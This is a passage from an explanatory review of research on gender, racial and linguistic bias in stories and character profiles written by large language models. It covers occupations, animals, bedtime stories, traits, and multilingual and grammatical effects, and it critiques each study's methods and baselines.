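Chen and colleagues suspect that the lean towards women comes from the later stages of training, in which developers show a model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people prefer. As evidence, they compare GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, which was built before this kind of training was common. Men were the main characters in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories. But GPT-2 XL is also smaller and learned from older text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the later training.

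*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested OLMo 3, whose developer publishes a copy of the model after each stage of training. Four of these copies wrote 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't state a gender. The first copy, the base model, had only learned to continue text. After the three later stages, the odds that a worker was female were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times as high as in the base model. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of women in a job from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%.

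This is the strongest evidence that later training increases the number of women, but some of the jump after the first stage may come from a change of prompt. A base model cannot follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the beginning of a first-person account to continue. The other three copies all had the same prompt, and the odds kept rising across them, but the margins of error overlap widely.

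OLMo 3's base model already leaned towards women. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, it wrote a higher share of women than US labour statistics report for nearly every occupation. Later training therefore seems to have strengthened this lean, whereas the comparison with GPT-2 XL suggested that training had reversed a lean towards men.

It is also unclear which part of the training has this effect. In the example answers from the first stage, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern explains the change. Results from other models are mixed. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022), which used questions about jobs instead of stories, found that models with later training tended to predict women more often for jobs that women already dominate. The trend was less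 clear for male-dominated jobs, although one model, Gemma 2 9B, predicted fewer men after training.

For animals, the role of training is still a guess. Walsh, the senior researcher on the animal study, told UW News that her team hypothesizes that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. The team could only test the models from outside because most are proprietary. Another guess, in the paper, is that developers have probably not adjusted their models specifically for animal stories. These guesses could both be true if a general habit of neutral wording carries over to animals. A simpler possible explanation is that "it" is normal English for a bear. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-4o but used neutral wording much less often, so there is no sign of a steady move towards neutrality at OpenAI.

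Both lines of research include OLMo 3 at the same size. After its later training, the model made workers female more often than labour statistics would predict in all but the most male-dominated jobs, yet only 3.2% of its animals were female.

### Equal shares, labour statistics or existing fiction

Researchers disagree about which baseline to compare these shares with. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* accepts both the US workforce distribution and an equal split of women and men in every occupation as possibly fair. Gadhia and colleagues use labour statistics only as a reference point and say that models need not match them. Chen and colleagues worry more about departures from reality. They argue that a large excess of women could misrepresent the workforce and create a new stereotype that women dominate jobs which, in reality, they do not.

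Labour statistics are a suitable benchmark for stories meant to portray a real workplace, but they carry present inequalities into fiction, differ between countries, and do not exist for wizards or bears. Equal numbers of women and men are an easier standard to apply, and give girls and boys the same chance of finding a character like themselves. But a realistic hospital drama with as many male nurses as female ones would misrepresent most hospitals.

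A third baseline is the fiction that people already read. The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) examined the animals in about 300 popular children's books. Walsh reports in *Animal characters* that males were twice as common as females, with no obvious improvement in the last 25 years. Comparing a model's stories with these books can show whether the model makes the imbalance worse, but a model that reproduced the same two-to-one ratio would match the baseline.

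Here is how some of the results above fare under each baseline:

| Result | Equal shares | US labour statistics | Existing fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's pilots are 40% to 60% men | Roughly fair | Too many women | No figure |
| GPT-3.5's carpenters are mostly men | Too few women | Roughly fair | No figure |
| GPT-4o's simple stories have 28% female words | Too few women | Does not apply | Close to the 32% on TV Tropes |
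| Six models' gendered animals are 5% female | Too few females | Does not apply | Too few; about 33% in picture books |

The match in the third row is only approximate, because the row compares two different word lists and TV Tropes describes fiction for a general audience rather than for children. The animal result is the best supported of the four because it fails against both baselines that apply to it and against the 25% from the human volunteers.

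Chen and colleagues' result depends more on the choice of baseline. Their models wrote too many women compared with labour statistics, and also compared with equal shares, since women made up well over half of the characters. Someone who used existing fiction as the baseline might reach a different verdict for each job. Someone who thought women should get extra visibility in fiction after centuries of male heroes might accept the total, but could still object to the ranking of jobs, in which carpenters remain men and nurses remain women.

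Neutral characters cause another problem for judging models by equal shares. A model that called every animal "it" would pass because its male and female shares would both be zero. OLMo 3 comes close to this. Its male and female shares differ by only 8.3 percentage points, compared with 63.4 for GPT-5.1, but it still writes more than three male animals for every female one. Finkley and colleagues therefore recommend that audits include neutral characters without treating neutrality as the goal, and that developers look for ways to spread genders more evenly across the characters that models invent.

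## Traits, actions and roles given to generated characters

Counting women and men shows who appears in a model's stories, but not how the model describes them or what it has them do. Researchers found gender differences in these descriptions and actions in some of the first language models that could write a readable story. Researchers have since looked for such differences using word counts, language models as judges, and close reading.

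### Looks, family and power in early models

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) had GPT-3, a model from 2020, continue sentences from 402 contemporary English-language books. Each sentence named a main character but contained no "he" or "she". GPT-3 continued each sentence five times, sometimes making the same character a woman in one story and a man in another. The researchers matched 7,334 such stories in pairs that shared an opening sentence, so the opening cannot explain a consistent difference between the stories about women and those about men.

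In these pairs, the women's stories contained more about family, feelings and appearance, and the men's more about war, politics and machines. According to a topic model with 50 topics, family took up 0.7 percentage points more of the women's stories than of the men's, and war took up 0.6 points less. These gaps are larger than they sound because an average topic takes up only 2% of the text. The words used for the women were also closer to a list of words for beauty, and those used for the men were closer to words for strength and dominance. There was no significant difference for intellect. GPT-3 seems to have picked up much of this from fiction, because the gender differences across topics were similar in its stories and in the books (a correlation of 0.84).

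Changing the opening sentence corrected only part of the imbalance. When the opening had the character do something intellectual, such as interpreting or criticising, GPT-3 wrote a more intellectual character. Openings with powerful actions had no similar effect on power. Even after these openings, characters who were not men scored lower on power than men did across all the stories.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, stated the character's gender outright. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions of imaginary people, covering every combination of five ethnic groups and three genders. They then looked for words that were significantly more common for one group than for the others. These included "beard", "jawline", "muscular" and "jeans" for men, and "petite", "delicate", "grace" and "curves" for women. The words for non-binary people, such as "identity",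 "norms" and "pronouns", were almost all about being non-binary.

Hardly any of these words are insulting. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the average description scored 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can still stereotype. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, for example, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, which implies that independence is notable in women but expected in men. The researchers suspect that such words come from OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias, but the company had not published enough about those efforts for them to check.

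### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

A more recent study by Muthukumarana and colleagues varied the gender of the listener instead of the character. They asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, each with one main character and a clear moral. Each prompt specified one of 12 narrators, one of 35 countries that the family came from, and whether the child was a daughter or a son. They planned five attempts at each combination with every model, for a total of 67,200 stories. After discarding refusals, failures and fragments, they had 62,873.

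They counted words from published dictionaries of agency, communion and narrower traits, leaving out words that the sentence negated. To compare the two sets of stories, they used a log-rate ratio:

G = ln(rate in stories for sons / rate in stories for daughters)

Agency words occurred 34.88 times per 1,000 words in stories for sons and 32.14 times in stories for daughters, so G = ln(34.88 / 32.14) = ln(1.085) ≈ 0.082, or 8.5% more for sons. Communion words occurred 46.00 times per 1,000 words for sons and 49.33 times for daughters, so G ≈ −0.070. When the researchers compared only stories with the same model, country and narrator, G stayed at 0.082 for agency and was −0.069 for communion, or 6.7% fewer communion words for sons.

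The table gives their adjusted percentages for eight categories. The last column converts the difference in rates into a number of words per 150-word story.

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Change for sons | Difference per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% | +0.41 |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% | −0.50 |
| Assertive | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% | +0.47 |
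| Able | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% | +0.41 |
| Sociable | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% | −0.82 |
| Moral | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% | +0.08 |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% | −0.03 |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% | +0.003 |

A parent would not notice these differences in a single story. With one story a night, a son would hear one extra assertive word about every two nights, and a daughter would hear one extra sociable word on most nights. The career difference looks large as a percentage, but it comes from only 320 words in the whole collection. At these rates, a son would hear one more career word than a daughter about every 330 stories.

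The log-rate ratios for agency and communion combine into a single score, which the researchers call recipient stereotype alignment:

alignment = G(agency) − G(communion) = 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151

A positive score means that stories for sons use more agency words relative to communion words than stories for daughters do. Since e^0.151 ≈ 1.163, the ratio of agency words to communion words is 16.3% higher for sons. The unadjusted rates give a similar result, with about 76 agency words per 100 communion words in stories for sons and about 65 in stories for daughters.

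All 15 models with enough usable stories had positive scores, but the scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, 0.402, which means its ratio of agency to communion words was about 49% higher for sons. Mistral 7B's score of 0.025 was too small to distinguish from zero.

Two models can also reach similar scores in different ways. GPT-4.1 used almost the same amount of agency language, or words about drive, for sons and daughters (0.009), but fewer communion words, or words about warmth, for sons (−0.066). Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons (0.096) but almost the same amount of communion language for both (0.002).

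Across the pooled models, the difference between male and female characters went in the same direction for every narrator and country. The narrator's gender made little difference to agency or communion overall, but it affected the number of sociable words. A father's son got about 22% fewer of these words than his daughter, while a grandmother's grandson got about 9% fewer than her granddaughter.

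The counts cover every character in a story, and the main character need not have the same gender as the child who hears it. Models may tend to give girls a heroine and boys a hero, and describe the two differently. They may also write gentler stories for girls whoever the main character is. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not separate these two explanations. Their counts also matched human readers' impressions much better for communion than for agency. They therefore treat the results as evidence that the stories' vocabulary leans toward stereotypes, not as proof that girls see fewer possibilities in the stories.

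### A test inside one small model

Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference inside Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. The model processes text in 28 layers, each of which represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to tell from the numbers for the end of the request whether the story was for a daughter or a son. For countries left out of its training, the probe was right at least 99.7% of the time at each of three layers.

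This is a modest result, because the request states the child's gender and the model only has to keep track of it. To test whether those numbers cause the difference in vocabulary, the researchers swapped them between matching requests for a daughter and a son. As a control, they made random changes of the same size. If the numbers caused the difference, a son's story with a daughter's numbers should have had more communion words and fewer agency words than its control.

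Swapping activations between story requests for sons and daughters had no reliable effect in any of the 12 comparisons, which covered three layers, two kinds of word and both directions of swap. Without any swaps, this model used about nine fewer communion words per 1,000 in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. The largest change from a swap was 1.4 communion words per 1,000. It came from putting a son's activations into a daughter's request, which increased communion words when it should have reduced them.

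The margins of error are narrow enough that probably none of these swaps transferred the whole difference. But each swap changed the numbers only at the end of the request and in only one layer. The child's gender was still present earlier in the request, where the model could refer back to it as it wrote each word. The experiment therefore located the information without showing how it affects the story, and another layer or position might still matter.

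### Warmth from both directions

Masoudian and colleagues reversed the usual test by naming a trait and seeing which gender appeared. Five models wrote simple children's stories that had to follow one or more of 25 traits, such as "caring", "gossiping", "reckless" and "leadership", or have a certain kind of ending. The researchers used psychological studies to label most of these traits as stereotypically female or male. They then measured the male share of all the gendered words and names in each story. These are the averages, converted from the gender gaps they report:

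| Model | No trait | One male-typed trait | One female-typed trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 47.2% | 50.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 71.3% | 74.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 69.3% | 76.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 76.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 76.5% | 61.3% |

Changing a male-typed trait to a female-typed one lowered GPT-4o's share of male words by about 15 percentage points. The drop was 18 points for the largest DeepSeek model and less than 2 for the smallest, which also got the lowest ratings for including the requested trait. In the other four models, male words remained the majority even when the trait was female-typed.

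Comparisons with the "no trait" column are less reliable because the prompts with traits also said that the story should be about humans, and the prompt without a trait did not. Finkley and colleagues found that models rarely make animals female, so some of the male words in the "no trait" column could refer to animals. One of Masoudian and colleagues' main conclusions is that including any trait reduces the male lead, but the mention of humans may explain part of the reduction.

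Their measure covers every character in a story, so it also cannot show who has the trait. The results show which genders models tend to write about when a trait comes up, which is a looser association than giving the trait to a particular character.

A benchmark built around relationships can show which character in a pair a model gives a trait to. Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, wrote 1,440 prompts about a man and a woman in a shared situation, such as two teammates arguing over a presentation or a careers adviser meeting a client. They avoided pairs that carry a gender stereotype, such as a doctor and a nurse. Each prompt came with an image, and six models that accept images wrote a short profile of each character, then a story.

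For each profile, Xu and Wang calculated what share of the words about warmth or competence concerned warmth. In five models this share was about 3 to 8 percentage points higher for the woman, but in Gemini 2.0 Flash it was about 3 to 4 points higher for the man. Gemini's gap was largest between equals and in commercial relationships, and Xu and Wang suggest that the model may be overcorrecting for stereotypes about competence. The other five models also used more emotion words for the woman, while Gemini used more for the man. In a smaller comparison, the gender difference in warmth was larger when a man and a woman appeared in the same story than when each appeared alone, so tests with a single character may miss part of the bias.

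The most consistent stereotype in these studies is that women and girls are warm. Most models connect them with caring and friendliness, whether researchers change the listener, change the trait or put two characters side by side. The effect is usually modest. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed it, and Gemma 3 12B showed no difference in communion between daughters and sons.

### Male villains and strong heroines

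Stereotypes about men extend to bad behaviour. In Masoudian and colleagues' stories, the share of characters who were male was about 17 percentage points higher for unpleasant male-typed traits, such as "tyrannical" and "reckless", than for pleasant ones, such as "leadership" and "assertiveness". In the bedtime stories, words for immoral qualities were 19% more common for sons, although words for moral qualities were also slightly more common. This fits the tests of moral judgement in which models blamed men more readily than women.

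The pattern is starkest in *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories* (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2025), a study of only 15 stories. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote five stories of about 500 words. Each story had to include five roles adapted from Propp's: a main character, a villain, a helper, a dispatcher and a "desired character", the researchers' neutral name for the princess. The researchers then analysed the descriptions, actions and plots by hand.

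All 15 villains were men, as were about two thirds of the helpers. If each villain had an even chance of being a woman, all 15 would be men about once in 33,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because the stories were not independent. Gemini, for instance, named its main character Elara every time.

Eleven of the 15 main characters were women, including all of Gemini's and Claude's but only one of ChatGPT's. These women climb ridges, search dangerous places, confront their enemies and make difficult decisions, so they would probably score highly on a count of agency words. But a man often takes the decisive action. In one of Gemini's stories, the heroine flees the villain and the man she desires saves her. In another, a mysterious messenger stops the final confrontation. When the conflict in Claude's stories becomes physical, a man typically steps in to protect the heroine.

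A word count would miss who resolves the crisis, even if it showed how often the heroine acts. In the sketch of Ruth Hallam, somebody else also has to rescue her.

ChatGPT's four stories with a male lead were more traditional on the surface. In two of them, the man rescues a woman, his sister in one and a romantic interest in the other. But ChatGPT also wrote the sharpest criticism of this convention, in which a rescued woman tells her rescuer, "You didn't save me. You only broke the cage."

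Raffini and colleagues conclude that changing the gender of the lead does not remove the stereotype. This seems right for the stories in which a man saves the heroine, but some of their other readings are debatable. In one story by Gemini, a female captain tries to rescue a man and fails, and everyone dies. They suggest this means the old pattern cannot be overturned, but the story could equally be a tragedy, especially since their prompt required every story to end in a "catastrophe". With only five stories per model, the differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are no more than suggestive.

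Xu and Wang's much larger set of stories supports the finding about female leads. They had other language models judge which character was the lead, meaning the one who deals with the conflict or guides the cooperation, and they report the correlation between gender and being the lead. For GPT-4o, the correlation was −0.453 with one judge. Among stories with exactly one lead, this means that the woman had the role in (1 + 0.453) / 2 ≈ 73% of them. With another judge, it was 63%. For the other five models, the range was 66% to 69% with the first judge and 55% to 58% with the second.

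In stories about a woman and a man, the models show bias by making the woman the lead more often. Having a single lead is not itself a sign of bias, since one character dominated about as often when Xu and Wang had four of the models write about two women or two men. The results for social status are less stable. Among GPT-4o's stories where the judge found a difference in status, the woman ranked higher in 57% according to one judge and 63% according to the other. When the researchers replaced the pictures with blank images, the 57% figure fell to about 49%.

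Men were slightly more likely than women to be complex characters, which Xu and Wang define as having both good and bad personality traits. The correlation was at most 0.068, again for GPT-4o, which corresponds to a gap of no more than 6.8 percentage points. For most of the other models it was below 0.035, and with one of the judges only GPT-4o's result was statistically significant. Xu and Wang describe the overall pattern as a superficial elevation of women, who lead the plot but seldom become vivid individuals. The evidence that women lead the plot is much stronger than the evidence that they seldom become vivid individuals. In a check of 100 stories, the judges matched the majority view of four people about 69% of the time on the lead, 79% on complexity and 84% on status.

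Findings on agency depend on what researchers measure. Newer models use more agency words in stories for sons and often have men do the rescuing, but they are more likely to make a woman the lead. GPT-3 portrayed women as less powerful than men, a description that no longer fits these newer models well.

### Beauty, resilience and careers

The emphasis on women's looks has lasted longer. Raffini and colleagues found that the models often described women as graceful, pale and slim, but also as determined or resilient. Men were more often rugged, scarred, elderly or physically odd, and their personalities ranged from cruel to gentle. The women's personalities varied less, and were mostly strong, kind and intelligent. Raffini and colleagues compare the women to recent Disney heroines, and argue that a flattering type becomes a stereotype when a model uses it almost every time. Gemini emphasized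 beauty less than the other two models, and some of its women were physically strong. Lucy and Bamman and Cheng and colleagues also found an emphasis on beauty, but Raffini and colleagues' prompt required a physical description of every character, and their 15 stories are too few to show how common the pattern is in current models.

Resilience also turns up in ChatGPT's stories about ordinary life. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) requested 40 stories each about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and "a person" buying a car, getting through college, applying for jobs or having experiences. Resilience came up 27 times in the stories about women, 21 times in those about non-binary people, 16 times in those about men and 14 times in those about "a person". In the stories that Cheng and colleagues generated, words such as "determined" and "worked hard" also distinguished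 characters who fell outside the white male default, particularly women of colour. Calling a woman resilient compliments her but also implies that her life has been hard.

Gaba and colleagues also found that the men's goals were more often finding a job, escaping unemployment or providing for a family, while the women's stories emphasised growth and discovery. McKenna and Tshuma (2026) describe a similar contrast in their opinion article *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*. They gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, and found that men got plans and ambitions while women got emotions, relationships and caring roles.

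Some of Gaba and colleagues' counts are less stereotypical than this summary suggests. Rejection came up as a challenge six times for the women and seven times for the men, and determination came up 13 times for the women and five times for the men. The samples are small, and the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

The non-binary characters differed most clearly from the others. They spent much of their stories dealing with their gender, and being misgendered came up as a challenge 13 times. One chose a car that was "a reflection of their fluid identity". This matches Cheng and colleagues' finding that the words distinguishing non-binary people were mostly about being non-binary. When the prompt said only "a person", ChatGPT used "she" in 22 stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three, and the stories were more generic. Some of what these tests measure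 may therefore be a response to the mention of gender in the prompt, and would not appear if a user simply asked for a story about "someone buying a car".

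## Race, culture, language and non-binary characters

Most studies of gender in generated stories compare women with men, and most use English. But a model that treats women and men equally in English could still leave out Black women, or favour men when it writes in Hindi.

### Workers in 41 US occupations

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent US workers in 41 occupations. The prompt gave only the job and the country. Each profile had a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a biography, much like a writer's notes on a character. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. The researchers report over 1.5 million profiles in total, but these numbers come to 1,271,000 (41 × 31,000).

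Compared with US labour statistics for 2023, the profiles underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, averaged over the occupations and models. They overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. The gap for Black workers is smaller than for White workers but arguably more serious, because Black workers make up a much smaller share of the actual workforce. They are almost absent from the profiles for many occupations. GPT-4's profiles of security guards and bus drivers are among the few exceptions.

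Part of the White shortfall arises because the labour statistics can count one person as both Hispanic and White, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one label. If the statistics and the models both counted everybody once, the four gaps would add up to roughly zero, but they add up to −31 − 9 + 17 + 12 = −11. Even if all 11 points were taken off the White shortfall, it would still be about 20 points.

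The results also vary widely between jobs, which the averages don't show. All four models made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic, about 48 percentage points above the real share. The share of biologists who were Asian was 87 points too high for Mistral, and the share of librarians who were Asian was 82 points too high for DeepSeek. A few jobs like these can raise the average for a whole group. For an occupation with a typical share of Asian workers, the researchers estimated that Gemini's share was 12.6 points too high. The other three models' shares were 3 to 4 points too low in such an occupation, although these models greatly overrepresented Asian workers in a handful of others.

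"Modal" in the title refers to the most common value, which the models repeat far too often. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 did so for 99% of them. The models sometimes reversed the real majority. Women are 23% of US chefs, for example, but the majority of chefs in all four models' output. Of the 27 reversals, 20 made women the majority, which fits the excess of women that Chen and colleagues found in stories about jobs.

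Race varied more than gender, especially in Gemini, whose characters within each job were about as racially diverse as real workers. Even so, 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic.

### Missing combinations

An audit that checks race and gender separately can miss a group that is absent altogether. Suppose a model invents 100 scientists, and the auditor wants half of them to be women and a fifth to be Black:

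| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Men | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Both totals are exactly right, but there are no Black women. If race and gender were unrelated, there would be about 10 (100 × 0.5 × 0.2). The totals would be the same with any number of Black women from 0 to 20, so only a count of each combination, which researchers call an intersectional analysis, would show the problem.

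Van der Linden and colleagues could not compare combinations of race and gender with the real workforce, because their labour tables do not include them. But the profiles are public, so anyone could count the combinations in them. This would be worth doing for models that give nearly everyone in a job the same gender. If GPT-4 made its security guards and bus drivers men, for instance, it would have very few Black women in any job. The published averages do not show whether it did.

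### Summaries of real lives

In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) examined race and gender together in a task close to labelling. They used interviews with 154 real people, Black and white Americans who had described their lives to psychologists as if describing the chapters of a book. Three small models, two versions of Llama and one of Qwen, summarised each account and listed the person's core values. The models then repeated the task with an added sentence stating, for example, that the interviewee was a Black woman. This works like a gender-swap test, except that the account itself stays the same.

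For Black men, the added sentence made all three models less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth. Llama 3.1 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Averaging over all the white interviewees would have partly cancelled Llama's opposite changes for men and women, and averaging over all the men would have diluted the effect for Black men.

The summaries also differed when the prompt did not mention race or gender. They put more emphasis than the interviews did on work for Black women and on leisure for white women. Three psychology students read eight of the interviews in full and checked the summaries against them. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people, and gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men. One Black interviewee had described growing up with few good experiences of white people, and a model summarized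 this as "hatred for white people".

The researchers tested many values in many groups, so a few of the significant results may be due to chance. They also note that many of the shifts are small. Their privacy agreement limited them to models they could run themselves. The study makes it plausible that a character's race could change a trope label, but it did not test this. The same method would work for fiction, and for race, age, disability or sexuality. For example, a researcher could add a sentence saying that Ruth Hallam uses a wheelchair and see whether a model became more likely to choose "rescued captive" over "hero".

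### One plot for 236 countries

A model can represent every nationality equally and still tell much the same story about each, a pattern that counting nationalities would not detect. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, from a prompt that specified little more than the nationality. The stories used different national symbols but mostly shared a plot. The main character lives in a small town, or comes back to one, and settles some minor trouble there by reviving old customs and putting on an event for the community. Rettberg and Wigers call this narrative standardisation and consider it a form of bias in its own right.

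Traditional themes may also be more common in stories about some cultures than others. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysis of *Biased Tales* (Rooein and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of generated children's stories, suggests that stories about non-Western children emphasise traditional themes more often than modern ones. This is compatible with GPT-4o mini's tendency towards tradition everywhere, since a theme can be common in all countries and still more common in some. Gender differences seem to depend less on the country, at least in English. In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, they went in the same direction for all 35 countries.

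### Bedtime stories in eight languages

Ouyang and colleagues extended *Biased Tales* to English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. Their prompts asked for a bedtime story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child, and varied the parent, nationality, religion and social class. They ran the 2,916 combinations five times in each language on each of three small models, which produced 349,920 stories.

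Another model, Qwen3 14B, then listed each story's settings, cultural references and adjectives for the protagonist. In a sample of 800 stories, human checkers judged that the text at least partly supported about 86% of the listed attributes. They used translation tools for the languages they could not read.

In every language, both of the larger models used more words about caring and relating in stories for girls than in stories for boys. The words that were more common in boys' stories differed by model. They were about intellect in Qwen3 8B, especially in Arabic and Russian, and about agency in Llama 3.1 8B, especially in Japanese and Spanish. Qwen also set boys' stories more often in forests and by rivers, and girls' stories more often in kitchens and gardens.

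The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no difference between girls and boys on these measures. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary rather than to fairness. A model that describes every child with the same few words, such as "kind" and "brave", will show no gender difference on these measures.

Results in English did not reliably predict results in some other languages. Qwen's pattern of gender differences was similar in most of the languages, but Llama 3.1 8B's pattern in several languages had little in common with its English pattern and was sometimes closer to the reverse. The Swahili results are the least reliable because only 49% of the stories meant to be in Swahili passed an automatic language check (31% for Llama 3.1 8B).

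Ouyang and colleagues mostly examined one attribute at a time, though their design would allow an intersectional analysis, for example of working-class girls in Muslim families.

### When the grammar has a gender

Grammar can force a writer to reveal a character's gender, or suggest one by accident. Anyone could say "I went to the site" in English, but in Hindi a man would normally use "gaya" for "went" and a woman "gayi". Every German noun has a grammatical gender, even words that can refer to anybody, such as "die Person" (person, feminine) and "der Mensch" (human being, masculine).

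*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) used both nouns in German prompts for a fictional person with no stereotyped traits. Eight models each wrote about 2,000 descriptions. Four models described mostly women and four mostly men, with Claude 3 Haiku the most lopsided at 93% women. The character's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender in 53% to 80% of cases, depending on the model.

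GPT-4o mini had the highest match, at 80%, and 64% of its characters were women. If half the prompts used each noun, these two figures determine the share of women after "Person" (p) and after "Mensch" (m):

(p + m) / 2 = 0.64

(p + 1 − m) / 2 = 0.80

The solution is p = 0.94 and m = 0.34. Swapping one neutral noun for another would change GPT-4o mini's characters from nearly all women to about two thirds men. The same calculation gives 96% and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku, so the noun hardly mattered. An audit that used only "Person" would badly overestimate GPT-4o mini's bias toward women.

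Grammar can also distort measurements of gender bias. The Spanish for "curious" is "curioso" for a boy and "curiosa" for a girl. A program that treats these as different words will find a gender difference even if every child in the stories is equally curious. This could help explain why Llama 3.1 8B's adjectives for girls and boys differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Qwen3 8B's adjectives differed about equally in both groups of languages, so grammar does not have the same effect on every model. Counting pronouns also works less well in some languages than in English. In French, for example, "sa mère" can mean "his mother" or "her mother".

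### A male lean in Hindi

The same difficulty affects a comparison of English and Hindi. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short texts in the voices of Indian workers. Most of the texts are work documents, such as a teacher's lesson plan or a police officer's report, so they are only loosely comparable to fiction. Most prompts also gave the worker a high or low level of one of nine personality traits.

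To score a text, software measured how close the meaning of each sentence was to a set of stereotypically male sentences and to a set of stereotypically female ones. The most extreme sentence determined the score for the whole text. These are the percentages of texts that leaned male:

| Model | English, no trait | Hindi, no trait | English, with trait | Hindi, with trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 57.3% | 76.6% | 64.9% | 78.0% |
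| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.0% | 60.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55.3% | 62.2% | 55.7% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.7% | 54.0% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 39.3% | 46.0% | 51.3% | 59.4% |

Without a trait, five of the six models leaned further towards men in Hindi than in English. The exception was DeepSeek, where the reversal amounted to four texts. Each of these percentages comes from only about 150 texts, so a gap of less than about 11 points could be chance, and only GPT-5 nano and Gemma had larger gaps. The figures with a trait are more reliable because they come from 1,800 texts each. With a trait, all six models leaned further towards men in Hindi, and the gap was clearly larger than chance for GPT-5 nano, Mixtral and Falcon.

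Whether the gap reflects stereotypes is less certain. The Hindi word lists behind the score include ordinary verbs in their gendered forms, with the masculine "went" on the male list and the feminine "went" on the female one. A text could therefore score as male just because its narrator is a man. The texts with a trait have equal numbers of female and male narrators, so this effect should roughly cancel out if the models use the right verb forms. It would not cancel out in the texts without a trait, because a third of those have no stated gender and Hindi usually defaults to the masculine. A score of zero may also mean different things in the two languages.

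Some traits shifted the scores as much as gender did. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) moved texts towards the male side, but so did agreeableness and honesty. Openness and emotionality moved them towards the female side. Kumar and colleagues also compared individual texts, including two by Llama 3.3 about domestic workers with the same psychopathic personality. The woman secretly plans to upset her employer's stomach with extra spices, while the man orders biryani at the household's expense and cleans when he feels like it. The researchers see a stereotype in this contrast between covert and open aggression, though a single pair of texts can only illustrate it.

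### Film synopses in French and stories in Portuguese

A fairer comparison between languages would hold everything else constant. *CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026) presents a corpus built with this in mind. It contains 25,920 film synopses in English and French, generated by small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, with equal numbers for each genre, setting, protagonist's gender, and writer's gender and nationality. The prompts have the same meaning in both languages, though English can more easily leave a French scriptwriter's gender open, because French usually requires a choice between "français" and "française".

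The first results do not yet compare the two languages. In the action films, mercenaries and detectives were more often men, and hackers and journalists were more often women. Words such as "deadly" and "underworld" were more typical when the prompt cast the model as a male writer, and words such as "mother" and "closer" were more typical when it cast the model as a female writer. In the one synopsis that Escouflaire prints in full, the heroine is a fearless spy, but the other four characters are men. The prompt printed with it specifies a male protagonist, so either the model did not follow the prompt or the wrong prompt was printed. Researchers who use the corpus should therefore check the protagonist's gender in the text of each synopsis.

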